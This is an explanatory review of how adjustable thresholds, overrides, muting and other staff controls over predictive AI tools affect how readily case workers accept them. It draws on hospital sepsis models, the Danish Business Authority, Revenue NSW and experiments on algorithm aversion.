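# Adjustable thresholds, overrides and muting: how staff control over AI tools affects their acceptance and use

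## What staff can adjust, and what counts as acceptance

Organisations use predictive models to help employees decide individual cases. A hospital may use one to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a public authority may use one to estimate how likely a company registration is to be fraudulent. A nurse or an official still makes the decision, or prepares it for someone else. Such employees are case workers in the broad sense.

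Employers differ in how much control they give staff over AI tools. Some fix the model's behaviour centrally. Others let case workers change when the model raises a flag, overrule its advice or switch it off, in the hope that people will more readily use a tool they can correct. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani and colleagues, 2021) reports that a team leader in the machine-learning unit of the Danish Business Authority, which keeps Denmark's register of companies, said such powers had been a major factor in the uptake of its models. Testing that claim requires careful definitions, because "control" can refer to several different powers and "acceptance" to several different responses.

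### From score to flag

Most predictive models output a number. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product used at hundreds of American hospitals, gives each patient a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. Because the score alone doesn't indicate when a nurse should act, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the model flags the case.

Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, analyse such flags with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how a detector separates real events from background noise. A flag is a hit if the case needed action and a false alarm if it did not. When the model raises no flag, the result is a miss if the case needed action and a correct rejection if it did not. False alarms and misses occur because some patients without sepsis score higher than some who are developing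 it, and no threshold can separate the two groups cleanly.

Real counts show how lopsided the four results can be. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 32,642 patient encounters at the University of Michigan, 1,345 of which met the criteria for sepsis. They worked out the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of those cases, which turned out to be a score of 14. Scaled down to 1,000 encounters, their rates give roughly these counts:

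| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 hits | 163 false alarms |
| Not flagged | 16 misses | 796 correct passes |

Only 25 of the 188 flagged encounters (13%) involved sepsis, so a nurse working with this model would see six or seven false alarms for every correct one. She would not notice the 796 encounters that the model correctly left unflagged, because nothing happens on her screen in those cases. Staff therefore judge a model mostly by the top row of the table, which is where the errors are in this case.

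A lower threshold would catch some of the 16 missed cases but add false alarms, and a higher one would do the reverse. Botzer and colleagues point out that users can easily shift this balance but can do little to improve how well the system distinguishes events from non-events, which depends on the technology. The best balance depends on how common the event is and how much harm each type of error does. The right setting also differs between hospitals. To catch the same 60% of cases, the threshold had to be 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Each had tuned the model to its own past patients, and a hospital that copied another's threshold could have had very different rates of missed cases and false alarms.

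### Four controls

Moving the threshold changes which cases the model flags until somebody moves it again. It doesn't change the scores, and a user can quickly reverse it. There are good reasons to let users make this change. Botzer and colleagues give the example of intensive care for children, where normal heart rate varies with age and a single alarm limit would produce too many alarms for some patients. A quality control team might also want a lower threshold just after damaged products have reached the market.

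It is harder to decide who should control the threshold. If each case worker sets their own, two colleagues can receive different flags for the same applicant. If a team shares one, a change by one person alters everyone's workload, and a manager may want to approve it. Developers can also keep control of the threshold, or propose a starting value (a guidance threshold) that staff can change, as at the Danish Business Authority.

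An override is much narrower. The case worker rejects one recommendation, but the model and its threshold stay the same, so the next identical case will produce the same recommendation. The person deciding the case can normally do this alone, although an employer can require a written reason or a supervisor's signature. A nurse can dismiss a flag or treat a patient the model never flagged, though in the second case nothing on the screen prompts her to disagree. An override improves the decision when it dismisses one of the 163 false alarms and worsens it when it dismisses one of the 25 hits.

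Muting a model means stopping its outputs from reaching staff, either for a time or until someone has repaired it. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, report that the University of Michigan paused the alerts of an earlier version of the sepsis model in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. Here the institution muted the model in response to complaints, which differs from letting a nurse silence it on her own screen. Muting also removes correct alerts along with false alarms.

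A muted model can keep running, however. When the four health systems in the 2026 study moved their alerts to the new version of the sepsis model, they left the old one scoring patients in the background, which let the researchers compare the two on the same patients. An organisation that mutes a model this way can later check what its staff would have seen. Muting can also be partial. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that suppresses further alerts for eight hours after each one, which cuts repetition without shutting the model off.

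Staff can also change the model itself. Some tools include written rules that users may edit. Others learn from past cases, and developers retrain them on labels from case workers, who record the right answer for each case. Both change what the model outputs for a given case, so the tool may begin to flag different cases even if nobody has changed the threshold. Labels take effect only at the next training run, and their influence is then hard to trace or undo because each is mixed with thousands of others. For this reason, staff usually just provide the labels, while developers retrain the model and a manager or committee decides whether to use the new version. Overrides can also change the model if developers use them as labels. A case worker's decision about one applicant then affects how the model scores later applicants.

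Hospitals have had to settle these questions for ordinary alarms, such as those on heart monitors. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), accreditation requirements for American hospitals that took effect in January 2026, call for written policies on who has the authority to set alarm parameters, who may change them and who may set them to "off". The requirement lists these authorities separately. It covers clinical alarms and does not mention AI models, but hospitals could easily apply the same separation to them, so that an employee trusted to adjust a model's threshold would not necessarily be allowed to silence the model.

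### Equivalents in generative tools

Chatbots, writing assistants and AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps from a written instruction) often have no single score on which to set a threshold, so staff control them in other ways. An approval prompt pauses the tool before an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, until the user accepts or refuses. A refusal is an override because it applies only to that action.

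Permission settings are closer to a threshold because they apply to every future action, but they sort actions by type instead of by score. An agent might have permission to read a case file freely, to send a letter only after approval, and never to make a payment. Tight permissions produce prompts for many harmless actions, which resemble false alarms, while loose permissions let harmful actions through unseen, which resemble misses. Switching off a feature, such as the automatic summary of a case file, mutes it. Standing instructions, which a user writes once and the software adds to every request, come nearest to editing rules, although they do not change the underlying model. In a typical workplace, the individual answers the prompts, an administrator sets the outer limits of the permissions and decides which features are available, and only the developer can retrain the model.

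A chatbot user who dislikes a draft can object to it and ask for another, a form of control that scoring models don't really offer. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 16 practitioners and researchers in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. Some spoke more warmly of chatbots than of tools that issue a single recommendation, because chatbots allow this back-and-forth. This control is also harder to observe, because the final record may show only agreement even when a case worker has overruled the tool by rephrasing a question until the answer suited her.

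### Trust, acceptance and reliance

Researchers disagree about what to measure to determine whether staff accept a tool. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the later literature follows, treats trust as an attitude. It defines trust as the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are exposed to the consequences. Researchers usually measure this attitude with questionnaires.

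Acceptance is willingness to have and use the tool, and the best evidence of it is a choice to do so. Yu and colleagues, who prefer the word "adoption", distinguish an organisation's decision to procure a tool from a decision-maker's voluntary choice to consult it regularly. A hospital can easily procure a tool that its staff don't choose to consult regularly. Continued use and stated attitudes are weaker signs of acceptance, and where an employer makes consultation compulsory, usage logs are very weak evidence of willingness.

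Reliance is behaviour, namely the degree to which a person's decisions follow the tool's outputs, whether or not those outputs are right. A common measure for numerical judgements is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a loan officer puts the risk of default at 10%, sees a model output of 30%, and settles on 25%. The officer has moved 15 of the 20 percentage points toward the model's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be the same even if the model's figure were badly wrong.

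Studies have often blurred these measures. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a position paper on research into explainable AI, compare two experiments that both set out to measure trust but measured different things. One team counted how often people followed the machine's prediction and found that explanations increased "trust". The other used a survey scale and found that the explanation interface had no effect. Scharowski and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. Lee and See explain such gaps by the steps between attitude and action. An attitude leads to an intention and an intention to an action, but workload, self-confidence, lack of time and other factors can intervene. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not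 much trust.

Staff can therefore accept a tool highly and still rely on it poorly. Botzer and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes of a forecasting system whose users could change both the display and the forecasting model. These users were more satisfied than those who could not make changes, but their overall performance was no better, because some of them chose worse models and their forecasting errors grew. An evaluation based only on satisfaction would have counted the adjustable version as a success. However, users who chose an accurate model did significantly better than people who received forecasts from the same model and could not adjust anything. Satisfaction is also a stated attitude, so the result does not show that these users would have kept using the system if they had been free to stop.

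An employer presumably wants case workers to rely on the tool when it is right and on their own judgement when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to measure this. It calls accepting incorrect advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance". Simple agreement rates cannot distinguish these errors from good judgement. Someone who accepts every output of a model that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, without having shown any ability to spot its errors. The evidence is also thinner for workplaces than the number of studies suggests, since 20 of the 22 recruited novices.

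Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use a model that performs better than the person does. It often develops after people see the model make a mistake, and Raees and Papangelis also link it to people's confidence in their ability to decide without advice.

Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which a person follows a wrong automated output or fails to act because the automation gave no warning. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

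A single decision is not enough to show that either label applies. A nurse who dismisses a sepsis flag may be showing algorithm aversion, or she may have correctly recognised one of the 163 false alarms. To tell which, a researcher needs to know what happened to the patient and how often the nurse and the model are each right when they disagree.

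## Case workers who can move the threshold or mute the model at the Danish Business Authority

The Danish Business Authority is a government agency of about 700 people. It enforces Denmark's company and accounting laws and runs Virk, the website where firms register and file their accounts. Its register holds about 809,000 companies, which file about 292,000 annual statements a year. Case workers check these filings for mistakes and signs of fraud. The agency began exploring machine learning in 2016 as the volume of documents grew, and a year later it set up a Machine Learning Lab with its own data scientists.

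One group of researchers wrote two papers about the lab, drawing on interviews that began in August 2018. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020) was written for managers, and *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presented the full case study.

Four groups share the work. The lab builds prototypes together with case workers, who explain what a faulty or suspicious filing looks like. A steering committee decides which prototypes go into use, and outside consulting firms then install and maintain them. The case workers remain responsible for whether a model gives correct results, which includes evaluating it and having it retrained when necessary. The researchers documented eight projects at different stages of development:

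| Project | Input | Output | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's Statement | Text of auditors' statements on company assets | Probability that the valuations break the rules | Random forest |
| Bankruptcy | Register data and annual statements | Probability of bankruptcy | Gradient boosting |
| Company Registration | Register data, annual statements and VAT reports | Probability of fraud | Gradient boosting |
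| Land and Buildings | Text on accounting policies | Probability that the policies break the rules | Random forest |
| ID Verification | Photographs of identity documents | Text from the machine-readable part | PassportEye, a ready-made program |
| Recommendation | Data on how visitors use Virk | Suggested content | Undecided at the time |
| Sector Code | A company's description of its activities | Probability of each industry code | Neural network |
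| Signature | Image of a company's founding document | Probabilities of a physical signature, a digital one or none | Neural network |

Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees, which are sequences of simple if-then questions. Neural networks pass data through layers of calculations, and people usually find their results harder to explain.

### Moving the threshold

Case workers can move a threshold only on a model that produces a score and that they use themselves. This rules out ID Verification, which outputs text; Recommendation, which picks content for visitors to Virk; and Bankruptcy, which serves outside consultants who advise struggling firms. Staff could in principle have a threshold to move on the other five models. Asatiani and colleagues name one where they do, Company Registration, which looks for people who set up companies to commit fraud.

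The lab first trains the model to estimate the probability of fraud for each newly registered company. Its data scientists then suggest a threshold for flagging a company. Case workers are "free to move it up and down", according to a data scientist called Susan (all names are pseudonyms).

Suppose the guidance threshold is 0.7 and produces 80 flags in a week when the team can investigate only 50 companies. Raising it to 0.8 might bring the number down to 50, but any fraudulent company that scores between 0.7 and 0.8 would then go unflagged. In a quiet week the team could lower the threshold and look at more doubtful cases. Mark, another data scientist, said that when the lab judges its models, the choice between precise flags and a wider search depends partly on how much time the case workers have, so the lab discusses it with them.

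It is unclear how common this control was. In the findings of the full case study, Susan speaks of "some" of the lab's models. The methods section quotes an almost identical remark, in which the speaker begins a general statement, then corrects herself and limits it to "this model". The researchers also write that "expert" case workers may set thresholds, which suggests that not everyone could. They do not report whether case workers had separate settings or shared one, how far anyone could move the threshold, or whether the agency recorded changes.

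Staff also had a say in what a flag does. In one interview extract, a speaker who appears to be a case worker describes the developers asking whether a flag should stop a case or let it through with a label that staff could look up later. This choice affects where a sensible threshold lies, because a false alarm that halts an honest company's registration wastes the company's and the case worker's time, while one that only adds a label does little harm.

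### Muting a model

James, the lab's chief data scientist, described one occasion when case workers muted a model because its output was not good enough to use for anything. The problem then went back to the lab, which took the model down and retrained it. The researchers note that the lab could also replace a model at this point.

Muting therefore spared the case workers useless output straight away, and the lab learned from it that the model needed repair. The case workers stopped the output themselves, unlike the nurses who complained about the sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan.

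The design of the software probably made this easier. The agency uses many small models, each with a narrow task, and connects them loosely so that a fault in one has little effect on the rest. Jason, a team leader at the lab, said management would rather deploy small solutions than watch large projects fail. When staff mute one model, they lose one check, and the others can keep running.

Muting matters more for some models than for others. Staff who mute Signature can look for signatures themselves, which is slower but easy. Muting Company Registration takes away a way of finding fraud that may not be visible in any single document. James did not say which model the case workers had muted, how long it stayed off or what they did with the cases that arrived in the meantime.

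### The limits around both controls

The researchers describe the agency's approach as "envelopment", a term from robotics that the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Scott Robbins applied to AI. A factory robot's work envelope is the space its arm can reach. Factories mark this space on the floor and keep people out of it, so the robot can work safely even though it cannot recognise people. Similarly, an organisation may be able to use a model whose reasoning nobody can follow if it controls what the model encounters and what its outputs can do. Robbins lists five things to control: the situations in which the model operates, its training data, its inputs, its outputs, and the purposes it serves. The researchers call the agency's version "sociotechnical" because people have to set and maintain these limits.

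The Signature model shows why the first limit is necessary. When an outside tester gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, the model classified the picture as a signed document. It had been trained only on images of documents, so its output for anything else was unpredictable. The agency added a filter that checks whether an image shows a document before the model receives it. Moving the threshold would have been a poor remedy, because a score for a toy animal, high or low, carries no information about signatures.

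The agency also decided against online learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use. Its models stay the same until the lab retrains them. This makes them easier to control, but they can become outdated when the incoming data change. Daniel, a case worker in Company Registration, recalled a fraud case involving many bakeries. Looking for more bakeries would no longer help, he said, because the same businesses were now selling flowers or making computers. To catch such changes, the lab's data scientists talk regularly with case workers about how the models are performing. The agency also schedules reviews of each model and includes their cost in its plans from the start.

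A case worker verifies every decision suggested by a customer-facing model, and no model makes a final decision about a citizen or company. Jason gave a legal reason for this. If the agency forcibly dissolves a company, the company can take the agency to court. Because a person always takes part, the agency is legally required to present only that person's decision. The agency still wanted to be able to explain the model's contribution.

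A case worker can tell at a glance whether a document has a signature, so the lab was willing to use a neural network for Signature. Fraud is harder to spot, and for Company Registration the lab rejected a deep neural network as too complex to explain. It chose gradient boosting, which performed best in its comparison of models. Asatiani and colleagues call the chosen model explainable, but the later article gives gradient boosting as an example of a technique that makes decision trees far more difficult to explain. Case workers who adjusted the fraud threshold may therefore have had only a rough idea of why companies scored above or below it.

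Staff also verify only some of a single model's outputs. With Signature, they check documents that the model marks as incomplete or classifies with low confidence, while documents it marks as signed move on to the next stage. In a system like this, moving a threshold changes which documents staff check. The researchers therefore treat thresholds as part of the envelope, so case workers could adjust one of the limits meant to keep the model safe.

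The researchers found no discussion at the agency of the fifth limit, on the purposes a model may serve, and suggest that regulation had already settled the matter. However, James said the lab needed extra governance for one model to make sure it stayed within the original intentions. The model had started using more data about individuals' incomes, which are secret in Denmark, and the lab revised its record-keeping to monitor the model's output. The agency later developed a broader framework for evaluating its models.

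Envelopment is a helpful way to describe how these limits fit together. The evidence that it worked is limited mainly to the agency's adoption of several models and what its staff said about them. The researchers do not report how many errors the filter, the retraining or the human checks prevented.

### Whether control explains adoption

Jason, a team leader, credited these controls with the uptake of the models. He said the idea of a "control tower" had surprised him, and he called the controls "a major cultural factor". It is unclear whether he ended that sentence by speaking of the business "adoption" of the technology, as the 2020 article reports, or its "adaptation", as the 2021 article reports. "Adaptation" could mean that staff adjusted the technology to their work or their work to the technology.

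Jason was well placed to see how colleagues reacted to the models, but he worked for the lab that built them, as did Susan and James, whose accounts of thresholds and muting appear above. Of the 14 interviewees, nine belonged to the lab and four were case workers, only two of whom worked at the agency itself. The articles quote these case workers on training, explanations and fraud, but never on whether being able to move a threshold or mute a model made them more willing to use the models.

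This is partly because of the questions the researchers asked. They were studying how an organisation can use models that are hard to explain, and their published interview guide has no question about thresholds, muting or willingness to use the tools. Jason may therefore have raised the subject unprompted, which makes it less likely that he was telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear. The lack of such questions also means that nobody systematically asked the people whose behaviour he was explaining about his explanation.

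One of the researchers, a doctoral student, spent about every other workday at the agency and kept a field diary from September 2017. The diary helped the team confirm some of what people said in interviews. However, the agency paid half his funding, and the articles cite no diary entry about case workers becoming more willing to use a model once they could adjust it.

The researchers also did not measure adoption. They give no figures for how many case workers used each model, or how often they moved a threshold or muted something. Such figures would not fully settle the question, because Jason was talking about the ability to mute, and people might find a tool more acceptable because they could switch it off, even if they never did. But if only some models had adjustable thresholds, comparing their use with that of the others would have been a reasonable start. The researchers also say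 they could not examine the long-term effects of the agency's approach, so it is unknown whether case workers kept using these controls once the models became routine.

Staff might also have accepted the models for other reasons. Case workers proposed most of the projects, and people are presumably more likely to use a tool they asked for. Case workers also helped develop and train the models. William, who worked in Company Registration, said he was not very technical but that training a model and seeing the results had helped him understand it much better. The researchers connect this involvement with workplace democracy and a sense of empowerment. Case workers still made the final decision on each case, and could ask colleagues in the same organisation about a model that puzzled them.

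Researchers use "process control" to mean having a say in how a model is built, and "outcome control" to mean the power to change or reject its outputs. Case workers at the agency had both, and the study has no group with only one. Jason's explanation is believable, but this case is not enough to establish how much of the adoption was due to thresholds and muting. In laboratory experiments, researchers can give people one form of control without the other.

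### Revenue NSW and Robodebt

Another public agency reported wide acceptance of an AI tool whose recommendations staff could overrule. *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) studied Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines for the Australian state of New South Wales. When people don't pay, the department can issue a garnishee order to take the money directly from their bank accounts. After it automated this process, the number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. Only 2% succeeded, and the software did not check whether the debtor was in hardship. Complaints rose, and the state Ombudsman concluded that automating the process without any human judgement was unlawful.

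In 2018 the department introduced a model that estimates how closely a debtor resembles people already known to be vulnerable. It uses more than 20 attributes, including age, address, the amount owed and any known history of imprisonment. The system removes likely vulnerable people from the garnishment list. A case worker then reviews the case, contacts the person and decides whether to offer an alternative to payment. Staff can override the model in either direction.

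Smith and colleagues identify this human discretion as one of six approaches that supported trust. One interviewee said that the human's right to override the machine "normally settles people's nerves". The department also chose a purpose that would help debtors, spoke openly about the model's weaknesses, involved a wide range of experts, tested and monitored the model carefully, and made sure that its use complied with the law. Some staff also worried that they would lose their jobs to automation. Control over individual cases would not have addressed this worry, and one manager held fortnightly meetings where employees could ask about it.

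The best numerical evidence comes from complaints, which fell by 87%, from 214 in 2015–16 to 28 in 2019–20. The Ombudsman attributed the fall to the model. But the department also began leaving a minimum balance in people's accounts in 2016 and added human oversight of garnisheeing in 2019, and both changes could have reduced complaints. Complaints also reflect debtors' reactions, so they are little evidence of whether case workers wanted the tool. The study's evidence on that question comes mostly from interviews in which people looked back on a project that had already won an award.

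The researchers contrast this case with Robodebt, a system that Australia's federal welfare agency introduced in 2016 to recover supposed overpayments. It sent debt notices automatically, some of them wrong, and people had to prove they did not owe the money. The agency kept it running for three years despite ample evidence that it was inaccurate, and the scheme turned out to be unlawful. The agency's leaders claimed staff could exercise discretion, but staff had instructions to accept the calculations and discourage people from contesting them.

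Robodebt is good evidence that an override on paper may have very little effect, but weaker evidence that real discretion made Revenue NSW's model acceptable, because the two systems differed in almost every other respect. Robodebt demanded money from people, while the Revenue NSW model could only spare them from having it taken. If that model wrongly classified someone as vulnerable, the department lost some revenue for a time, and staff could correct the mistake later.

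Revenue NSW in Australia concluded from years of legal scrutiny that human oversight was insufficient unless the person actually reasoned their way to a judgement. The Danish agency's legal argument, as Jason described it, was that a human always takes part in its decisions. If the Australian standard applied in Denmark, taking part would not be enough, and the agency would need to know how carefully case workers examined the models' suggestions.

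### Dismissible flags at the US Social Security Administration

Insight, a tool for American disability claims, gave staff a different kind of freedom. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes it as software that checks written decisions for roughly 30 kinds of quality problem. Staff run it with a click and receive alerts about possible errors. It doesn't decide any part of the claim or recommend a remedy, and staff are reminded in training and on screen to treat an alert as the start of their own analysis. They can therefore dismiss any alert they think is wrong, but the paper mentions no threshold that they can move.

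The agency first offered Insight to some of its appeals staff in early 2017 and let them choose whether to use it. In a survey of those who tried it, a large majority found its feedback accurate and easy to interpret. The agency then extended it to all appeals staff later that year and to the hearings level in 2018. The survey results are probably biased in the tool's favor, since people who expected to dislike it could have declined to try it. Kurt Glaze, who created Insight, and Gerald Ray, who helped lead the office that introduced it, also co-wrote the chapter and had a stake in the result.

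Even so, the account suggests that staff can be fairly content with a tool whose sensitivity they cannot adjust, as long as they can disagree with it. Glaze and colleagues also offer an explanation unrelated to control. The agency had spent years clarifying its policies and training staff to apply them consistently before Insight arrived, so users were more likely to agree with how the tool applied the rules.

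## Experiments on whether control makes people willing to use a model

In an experiment, researchers can give randomly chosen groups the same model and let only some groups change its output. If those groups use the model more, the control is very likely the reason, because the groups should not otherwise differ in enthusiasm, training or kind of work. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. They tested a simple form of outcome control by letting some participants change individual forecasts.

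### Three studies of adjustable forecasts

Participants estimated the percentile ranks of real American high school students on a standardised mathematics test. A student at the 70th percentile had done better than about 70% of those who took the test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family socio-economic status. A statistical model estimated the ranks from the same facts, and the researchers told all participants that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

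The first study took place in a university laboratory, and 288 people completed it. They received $10 for an hour of experiments and could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. The bonus shrank by $1 for every five percentiles of average error beyond the first five, so a participant with the model's usual accuracy would earn about $2.

Before making 20 forecasts, most participants had to choose between using the model for all of them and relying only on their own estimates. Those who declined the model never saw its forecasts. If they chose the model, some participants had to use its forecasts unchanged, others could change each one by up to 10 percentiles, and others could change 10 of the 20 by any amount. Another group didn't have to choose, and its members saw every forecast and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

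The researchers ran the second study on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The 816 people who completed it received $1 and a bonus of up to 50 cents. This time the researchers varied how far people could adjust each forecast.

| Study | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model | Average change by those who chose it (percentiles) |
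|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 32% | – |
| 1 | Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 4.71 |
| 1 | Any amount, on 10 of 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.29 |
| 2 | None | 47% | – |
| 2 | Up to 10 percentiles each | 71% | 5.00 |
| 2 | Up to 5 percentiles each | 71% | 2.61 |
| 2 | Up to 2 percentiles each | 68% | 1.33 |

Letting people change the model's forecasts more than doubled the share who chose to use it in the laboratory study and raised that share by about half in the online study. In both studies, people who could not change the forecasts also made significantly larger errors than every group that could. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the larger errors to these people using the model less often, since they were no worse at forecasting than anyone else.

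The size of the permitted change made little difference. Cutting the range from 10 percentiles to 2 lowered the share of participants who chose the model from 71% to 68%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A change of 2 percentiles does little to correct a model that is off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so participants probably did not choose the model mainly because they expected to fix it. They also did not use the full range. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result but cared much less about having a lot of it. They did not test ranges below 2 percentiles or above 10, and they accept that the pattern might not hold there.

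An employer might therefore get most of the extra willingness by allowing only small adjustments, which keep decisions close to the model's output. This is attractive if the model is more accurate than the staff, as it was here. But if staff have important information that the model lacks, larger adjustments may improve the result, and a tight limit would prevent them.

The finding also doesn't apply directly to thresholds. With a limit of 2 percentiles, no forecast can change by more than that. But if case workers can move a fraud threshold only between 0.68 and 0.72, they can still change every company with a score in that range from flagged to unflagged, and there may be many such companies.

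### Whether the effect survives experience

Participants in the first two studies chose a method before they had tried adjusting any forecasts. The third study, which 818 people on MTurk completed, tested what happened after participants had used a method and learned how large its errors were. For a first round of 10 forecasts, the researchers assigned half the participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter to change them by up to 10 percentiles if they wished, and a quarter to change them freely.

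People who could make changes were more satisfied with the process. Those with a 10-percentile limit were about as satisfied as those with no limit. Neither group was significantly more confident than the unchanged-model group that the process had performed well.

After learning their average error, everyone chose whether to use the model alone, their own judgement alone, or a model they could adjust for a second round. More than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some form. Of the people who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it unchanged.

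This suggests that control can improve people's opinion of a model, and that some may later give up that control. But the participants with the unchanged model had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had no disappointing results to compare with the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues say this may have made these participants' own judgement look more attractive to them.

### Higher uptake and lower accuracy

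In the second round, people who relied on their own judgement were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for the model alone, 17.9 for people who adjusted it within the limit and 20.3 for people who adjusted it freely. Participants had chosen these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways. However, the researchers randomly offered either limited or unlimited adjustment to people who had started with the unchanged model, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors.

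Combining these errors with the choices from the second study gives a rough idea of where the benefit comes from. If 47% of people use a model they can't change and the rest rely on their own forecasts, the average error is about 21.5 percentiles. If 71% use a model they can adjust within the limit, the error falls to about 19.8. If the same 71% can adjust it without limit, the error returns to about 21.5. If everyone had to use the model unchanged, the error would be 18.2. Control improved accuracy here because it attracted people who would otherwise have ignored the model, and the limit kept them from making its forecasts worse.

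An employer who can require staff to use a model may not need to make them want to use it. Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested something closer to this situation in *Putting a human in the loop*. They gave the student task to 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, who could not choose to rely on their own judgement alone. Participants chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had selected human recommendations that were nearly identical to the model's.

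Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to submit its recommendation unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Those who could adjust it were also more confident in what they submitted, but less accurate. Their average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for those who could change nothing, a small but statistically significant difference.

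The increase in uptake is smaller than the 44 points in Dietvorst and colleagues' laboratory study, but the two figures measure different things because Sele and Chugunova let participants adjust the human recommendations too. Any general liking for adjustable advice would therefore have made both options more attractive. Dietvorst and colleagues found such a liking in a supplementary experiment, where the power to make small changes raised the share choosing an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69% and the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. Wanting control therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a particular dislike of algorithms.

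Sele and Chugunova's participants were poor at finding the model's worst mistakes. They changed 60% of the recommendations with large errors and 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to the ones with large errors. They had the same facts as the model and received no feedback during the task, so they presumably could hardly tell which recommendations were badly wrong. Even so, their average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 when asked whether a human should always monitor important algorithmic decisions.

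### Adjustment compared with explanation

People might want to adjust a model only because they can't see how it works. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested this with 280 people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Participants used the weather, time and type of day to predict how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour. Average demand was 190 bicycles, and the researchers told participants that the model was off by about 80.

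As in the student studies, some people had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, some could change them by up to 50 bicycles, and some saw every prediction and could use it however they liked. Half the participants also saw charts of how each factor affected the model's predictions. The model added these effects together, so the charts showed how it actually worked instead of an approximation.

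Being able to adjust predictions again increased uptake. Of those who could change the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not change them. The charts made little difference: 63.9% of people who saw them chose the model, and 60.2% of people who did not. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect such a small effect on accuracy reliably, so explanations may still have a slight benefit. But the results suggest that seeing charts once increases uptake less than being able to change the predictions.

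Average errors fell from 128 bicycles with no adjustment to 110 with limited adjustment and 100 with free use, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. In the third student study, by contrast, unlimited changes did more harm than limited ones. The results may differ because everyone in the free-use group saw the model's predictions, while people in the limited group who declined the model had to guess without them. Seeing a good prediction can prevent some very large mistakes. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had seen its predictions.

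### A say in how the model is built

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, repeated the test of outcome control and added groups with process control. They recruited participants on MTurk and Prolific. Their results only partly confirmed that outcome control reduces aversion, and they noted that such findings are difficult to reproduce. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, a workshop paper on the same research, concludes that involving users does not always make them rely more on the model.

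Process control made people more willing to use the model when they could choose the training algorithm, the procedure by which a model learns from data, but not when they could change the inputs. This is a little surprising, because most people can form an opinion on whether a particular fact should count in a prediction, while presumably few online workers know which training algorithm will predict best.

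Giving people both process and outcome control reduced aversion no more than giving them one. If people mainly want some influence, as the second student study suggests, either control may satisfy them. One control may also reduce the need for the other. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review of research on forecasting software, reports that people who can choose a model and its settings may make fewer adjustments afterwards. The people who still refused the model may also have objected to something neither control could change. If one control is enough, Danish case workers who had helped train a model might have accepted it even without a movable threshold.

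Giving users more control over training data can improve a model without making them trust it more. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) asked 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers, some still in training, to improve a model that predicts diabetes. Half could choose which patient measurements the model used and set upper and lower limits on their values. The other half selected from corrections that software had proposed. Everyone had 10 minutes and could retrain the model several times.

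Of the participants with direct control, 84% made the model more accurate, compared with 67% of the others. Trust rose slightly in both groups, with almost no difference between them, though with 37 people in each group the study could have missed a modest one. Both groups had some control, so the study compared more control with less. In that respect, its result fits the student studies, where allowing larger adjustments did not detectably increase willingness to use the model. However, Bhattacharya and colleagues measured stated trust and did not ask participants to choose between using the model and working without it.

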